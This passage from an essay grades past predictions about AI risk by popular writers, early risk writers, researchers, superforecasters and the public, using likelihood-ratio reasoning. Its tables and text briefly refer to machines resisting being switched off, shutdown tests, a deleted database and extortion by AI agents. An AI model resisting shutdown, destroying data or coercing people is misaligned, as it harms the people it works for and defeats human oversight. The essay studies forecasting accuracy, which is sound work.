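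| Switching off | Mainstream researchers | People will keep control | Held up so far; not yet due for superior machines | Never set out |
| Lockout | Popular writers | Machines, or people using them, will shut others out | Machines: did not hold up so far. People: held up | Held up in part: Joy foresaw dangerous individuals but dismissed computer networks |
| Lockout | Mainstream researchers | Malicious software will study its victims | Held up | Held up |
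| Jobs | Popular writers | Machines will take over human work | Held up in part | Mostly did not hold up: Brain expected manual jobs to go first |
| Weapons | Popular writers | AI will pick targets and start wars | Targets: held up. Wars: not yet due | Not yet due: no army has a system as intelligent as Warwick's |
| Emotional attachment | Mainstream researchers | People will bond with machines that only seem to care | Held up | Held up |

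Popular writers tended to be better at predicting what would happen than why. They were partly right that machines would resist being switched off, but wrong to expect this to come from a fear of death. They were also partly right that machines would take over some human work, but wrong to expect a wave of robot cleaners. The early risk writers' grades for predictions and reasons are closer together. Where Omohundro was partly right about what machines would do, he was also partly right about why. Mainstream researchers did best on harms that required technology only slightly more advanced than their own, and worst when they took slow progress as reassurance.

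Predictions that set an early date nearly always failed, whoever made them. Good's deadline was the end of the twentieth century, Vinge's was thirty years, and the figure attached to Warwick's book was ten years. All three deadlines have passed.

### From a record to a weight

To judge how far to trust a forecaster, you need to know how much the events surprised them compared with another forecaster. A grade doesn't measure that.

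Suppose that in 2000 two people judged the same four claims about AI. One gave each claim a 30% chance, the other gave each 5%, and three of the four came true. (These numbers are invented.) If the claims are independent, the probability each person gave to those particular results is the product of the probabilities they gave to the four individual outcomes.

- The worried forecaster: 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.0189
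- The calm forecaster: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.00012

The worried forecaster gave the actual events about 159 times the probability that the calm forecaster did, so the likelihood ratio is about 159 to 1. Multiplying a reader's starting odds by this ratio gives their updated odds. A reader who had thought the calm forecaster five times as likely to have the better picture of AI should now favour the worried one by about 32 to 1.

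Four claims produce that large a swing only if they are separate. If the three hits all restate one idea, they count as one hit. The sums become 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the ratio falls to about 4 to 1. The same reader would still lean slightly towards the calm forecaster. If the three hits come from two separate ideas, the ratio is about 27 to 1.

The six popular fears are mostly versions of one idea. Machines that resist shutdown, lock people out or start wars are all powerful machines acting against their owners' wishes. Anyone would have worried about all three or none, depending on whether they found that idea believable. The writers also drew on the same films and on one another.

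The outcomes are also correlated, because the shutdown tests, the deleted database, the extortion and the weak market for young programmers all depended on one development, language models that could act as agents. If that technology had failed, most of the fears that partly held up would not have.

Another problem is that hardly anyone gave a probability. Arent Greve's 30%, in the Pew survey of 2006, is a rare exception. Warwick wrote that things "will" happen, and film-makers weren't forecasting. So the scorer has to guess what number a writer would have given, and the result depends heavily on that guess. In the example with four independent claims, reading the worried forecaster's "will" as 10% gives a ratio of 8 to 1, while reading it as 90% gives more than 600 to 1.

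By the same arithmetic, seventeen years without a large-scale loss of control is only weak evidence that reassurers such as the AAAI panel were right. Few of the people who worried about AI in 2009 thought catastrophe likely by 2026. If a worried person gave it a 10% chance and a calm one 1%, the absence of a catastrophe favours the calm one by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

A single-digit likelihood ratio seems about right for the popular fears as a whole, compared with dismissing all of them. This is a judgement, because nobody can recover the probabilities needed to calculate it. A ratio of that size is enough reason for a dismissive person to reconsider, but not enough to treat Warwick as an authority.

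### False alarms

In the invented example, each hit multiplies the worried forecaster's standing by six, because 30% is six times 5%. Each false alarm divides it by only 1.36, so it takes about six to cancel one hit. People who warn of unlikely disasters can therefore be wrong quite often without losing standing overall.

A group's intuitions about danger earn weight when they distinguish dangerous technologies from harmless ones. Suppose two of ten new technologies turn out to be dangerous. A person who fears all ten will be right about both, but their warnings carry no information, because they would have warned either way. Another person fears the two dangerous ones and two of the eight harmless ones. This person warns every time there is danger and a quarter of the time when there isn't, so each warning should quadruple the odds you give to danger.

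The year 2000 bug is the usual example of a false alarm. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The collapse predicted for 1 January 2000 did not happen. As Pethokoukis notes, the United States had no general power cut at midnight, as some people had feared it would.

Many programmers think the Y2K disaster didn't happen because they prevented it. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and some of the programs they missed did go wrong. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Sceptics reply that countries such as Italy and Russia prepared far less and came through about as well, but those countries depended less on computers and could use software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed.

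The technical warning and the prediction of social collapse are most fairly judged separately. Unrepaired programs did fail, so the technical warning held up. Society did not collapse, so the unconditional prediction was wrong, but nobody can test whether it would have collapsed without the repairs. In either case, the alarm began with programmers and managers and spread from them to the public, so it is a poor test of lay intuition.

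The fear of self-replicating nanomachines was more clearly mistaken. Joy wrote in 2000 that the breakthrough needed to build them seemed quite likely within 20 years, and it did not happen in that time. Pethokoukis raises a similar excuse, that the alarm may have prevented the danger. The American government's nanotechnology programme, launched in 2000, drew early excitement about machines that build things atom by atom but never pursued them, possibly because of fears like Joy's. This excuse is much less convincing than the one for the year 2000 bug, because programmers could point to faults they had found and fixed, while nobody had a working nanomachine to give up.

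Ordinary people apparently did not fear every new technology. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, told podcast host Rob Wiblin about a Pew poll from 1999, when roughly 40% of Americans used the internet. In that poll, 62% liked having so much information within reach. Some mentioned privacy and some complained about slow connections, but Yam saw nothing like today's anxiety about AI. She said the two cases weren't directly comparable, because people chose to go online but often can't tell when they are dealing with AI.

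So the public does distinguish between technologies to some extent, but it is harder to say whether it does so well. The internet later caused many problems that few people worried about in 1999. Yam also pointed out that films had prepared people to fear AI, while nothing similar had prepared them to fear smartphones.

### The case for trusting the early risk writers

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He expected to hear about malaria nets and was dismayed to find everyone talking about AI. He warned in a Vox article that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says it is now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

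He says he was wrong partly because he assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for the shock. None of them were, and he took their silence as evidence that it wasn't. He now thinks those institutions were bad at prediction, or had little reason to try. He also distrusted any argument that needed several leaps of imagination, but in this case such arguments worked "shockingly well". As a result, he now has much more trust in the people who were predicting transformative AI over a decade ago.

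They have some short-range successes too. Matthews cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose late-2024 forecasts for 2025 were very accurate, except that they underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews put the likely figure at $650 billion to $700 billion.

Matthews chose these people after seeing whose predictions had held up, though, and most of them are not the early risk writers. Cotra and Aschenbrenner came to the subject years after Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Matthews also now works for a large funder of AI safety research. He credits the people he chose only with seeing that AI could be hugely important and could improve quickly. They disagreed about the danger then and still do, so their being right about AI's importance does little to show who is right about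 catastrophe.

In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews, henryaj argues that some of the people who took the danger seriously partly brought about what they had forecast. They went on to invent training methods and push for the larger models that made AI powerful, though henryaj admits that all this might have happened without them.

### The case against

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined the record of Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in detail in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He thought that readers frightened by Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom should not adopt it on Yudkowsky's authority.

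Two of the predictions he found had plainly failed. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default. Joy raised the same false alarm, but with a later date. In 2001, Yudkowsky's institute expected its own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

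A third prediction isn't formally due but looks bad. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described the scenario he tended to picture as "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team with a few deep insights and little computing power would write a program clever enough to rewrite itself, and the world would change very quickly after that. Hanson thought this underrated computing power and what he called content, meaning roughly what we would call data. The AI of 2026 needed colossal amounts of both. (Hanson had his own miss, since he praised a project to type common sense into a computer by hand.)

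Garfinkel acknowledges that he chose the bad predictions on purpose and that a complete review would look better. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would have to correct something in the post. The predictions he chose still show a pattern of dramatic claims, made with very high confidence and with dates that were too soon.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. People with clean records often have them because they never made a large claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but would still give his picture of the world a lot of weight after correcting for that. He argued that such a thinker's help in deciding which ideas to take seriously matters more than the exact probabilities.

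Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, replied that they matter a great deal to anyone making decisions. If AI is about 99.99% likely to kill everyone, as Shah took Yudkowsky to believe, then work to prevent a pandemic that would end humanity helps only in the one case in 10,000 in which people survive AI. If the likelihood is 50%, that work helps in half of all cases, which makes it 5,000 times as valuable.

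Yudkowsky and Omohundro deserve a lot of credit for asking in 2008 what a machine would do if someone tried to turn it off, when nearly everyone else thought the question belonged in films. But having asked it early does not make a later risk estimate of 99% more credible than another careful person's 5%.

The wider circle had the same strengths and faults. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler all belonged to the Extropians, an online group of the 1990s who hoped technology would let people overcome death and other human limits. Maxwell Tabarrok read their archive for *A double feature on the Extropians* and was repeatedly surprised by how much of today's argument about AI and extinction they had covered by 1996. But he also describes forecasts from 1995 in which Drexler and six others gave dates for unlimited lifespans and for machines that eat asteroids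 and reproduce, neither of which has arrived. Matthews himself cites Tabarrok's review as a case of such speculation "going badly wrong".

Scores for futurists also depend heavily on the scorer. Armstrong's volunteers gave Kurzweil 43%, while the programmer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% in *Futurist predictions*. Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the names himself.

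### AI researchers and trained forecasters

The best argument for trusting mainstream researchers' intuitions is that they know the technology. The AAAI panel's worries about malicious software, liability and artificial sympathy all came true, and the engineers who told Pew that people would still be in charge in 2020 were right. These predictions took little imagination, but they did require knowing what existing technology could almost do.

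They have been much worse at predicting how fast AI would progress, both in 2009 and since. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

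People who know how to build AI also haven't necessarily thought about how it might go wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the name for Omohundro's argument that many different goals lead to the same instrumental goals. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. Unfamiliarity may make people less worried, but it may also be that people who already find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

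Superforecasters are another candidate. They have excellent records in forecasting tournaments on questions such as elections and wars. Tournaments funded by American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015 showed that scoring predictions can identify people who forecast far better than average. Unlike those who made predictions in the 1990s, superforecasters state probabilities and learn from their mistakes. If skill at prediction is general, they should also be the best judges of AI.

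The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts on subjects ranging from the price of hydrogen to the end of humanity, and tried to persuade one another. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's review *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

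| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

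We can now calculate the likelihood ratio from probabilities that forecasters actually gave, rather than invented ones. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists over the superforecasters. But all four rows reflect much the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. If we count them as one surprise, the ratio is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, depending on which row we use.

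Even that smaller advantage may come partly from enthusiasm. People who work on a technology seem to expect a lot of it, and AI happened to meet high expectations. On climate technology, the specialists did worse than the superforecasters. They expected devices that pull carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. The specialists were also further out on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable power.

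Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Judged by individual forecasts, neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Members of the public did far worse, even though the sample was educated. Their typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

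Other evidence on AI supports the same conclusion. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting experiment on AI tests between 2021 and 2023. According to the summary in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and were still doing so in the second year, after machine-learning researchers had adjusted. The experiment isn't fully independent of the tournament, because both used the MATH test.

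Todd looked at the 18 months up to October 2026 and ranked the groups in a similar order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, specialists did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, but by his own assessment he still underestimated how fast AI would progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on employment or economic output.

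Trained forecasters do change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel that rates how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap between the two groups.

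Their lead over machines is also shrinking. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters competed on general questions against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the professionals came out ahead, but by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. They had won clearly a year earlier.

This evidence doesn't show who is right about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Better accuracy on the questions that have been answered gives little reason to prefer one group's estimate, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risk.

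### What the public fears and what it expects

The public has an advantage over every expert group because most people don't make their living from AI. Their broad worry, that a capable machine may not do what its owners want, has also held up better than the AAAI panel's plan to explain to the public why scientists felt comfortable. Someone with that worry but no theory would have been less surprised by the events of July 2026 than many people with doctorates.

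Pew surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts, and Yam discussed the differences with Wiblin. Among the public, 56% were highly concerned that people would lose their jobs to AI, compared with 25% of experts. About half of the experts would trust AI with important decisions, but only 13% of the public would. Experts also overestimated how often Americans dealt with AI. Nearly 80% of them thought it was several times a day or more, while 27% of Americans said it was. Neither group had much faith in governments or companies to regulate AI.

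When Pew asked people to describe the risks in their own words, a notable share brought up *The Terminator* or *2001*. The public's views in 2025 therefore can't independently support the fears of 1997, because people have largely been watching the same films. But their most common worries were that AI would weaken people's ability to think and to get on with one another. One teacher wrote that AI was slowly taking over traits such as curiosity, which adults still needed to pass on to children. These fears don't match the plot of any famous story, but they are too new to judge.

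The public fears AI more than the experts do, yet expects less of it. On the panel's scale of importance, the public's average was 7.25, well below the experts', and it had barely moved in nine months. When the panel began, the public expected less progress than the experts in about 70% of comparable forecasts, according to a summary attached to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The public's fear seems to come from distrust of the people in charge and a dislike of having AI imposed on them, rather than from an expectation that machines will improve rapidly.

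The public deserves little credit for correctly sensing that "something may go wrong with this", because the claim is so broad. Collins deserves little credit for writing that networks are hard to predict for the same reason. The public's sense of danger is a good reason to look for problems, but it helps very little in finding them.

### Whom to ask about what

The groups earned their weight on different kinds of question, and each tends to make its own kind of mistake.

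- **Which dangers to think about at all.** Start with the early risk writers and their successors, who took machine goals and shutdown seriously before there was anything to test. Expect too much confidence, dates that are too early, and attachment to one route to disaster. *Futurism’s Track Record*, an informal review of old technology predictions, reports the same pattern in futurists generally: good on what will be possible, too early on when, and poor on what it will do to society.
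- **What can go wrong in the next few years.** Mainstream researchers have the best record here. Discount their reassurance once it extends to machines much more capable than the ones they know, and ask for the argument about control if all they offer is a remark about slow progress.
- **How fast AI will improve.** Extend the recent trend before asking anyone. Then prefer AI specialists to superforecasters, while remembering that specialists are enthusiasts. For company leaders, Todd suggests reading "in six months" as six to 18 months.
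- **Slow-moving numbers such as employment and growth.** Use the median of many trained forecasters, which is more accurate than most of them individually. They will tend to be late when something breaks the trend.
- **What people will resent or refuse.** Ask the public, since its distrust is itself a fact that governments and companies have to deal with. Ignore the details when they come from a film, and don't rely on it for dates.
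- **Whether AI will cause a catastrophe.** Nobody has a record on this. Weight from other questions carries over only weakly, so a reader has to examine the arguments, and should be suspicious of any estimate close to 0% or 100%.
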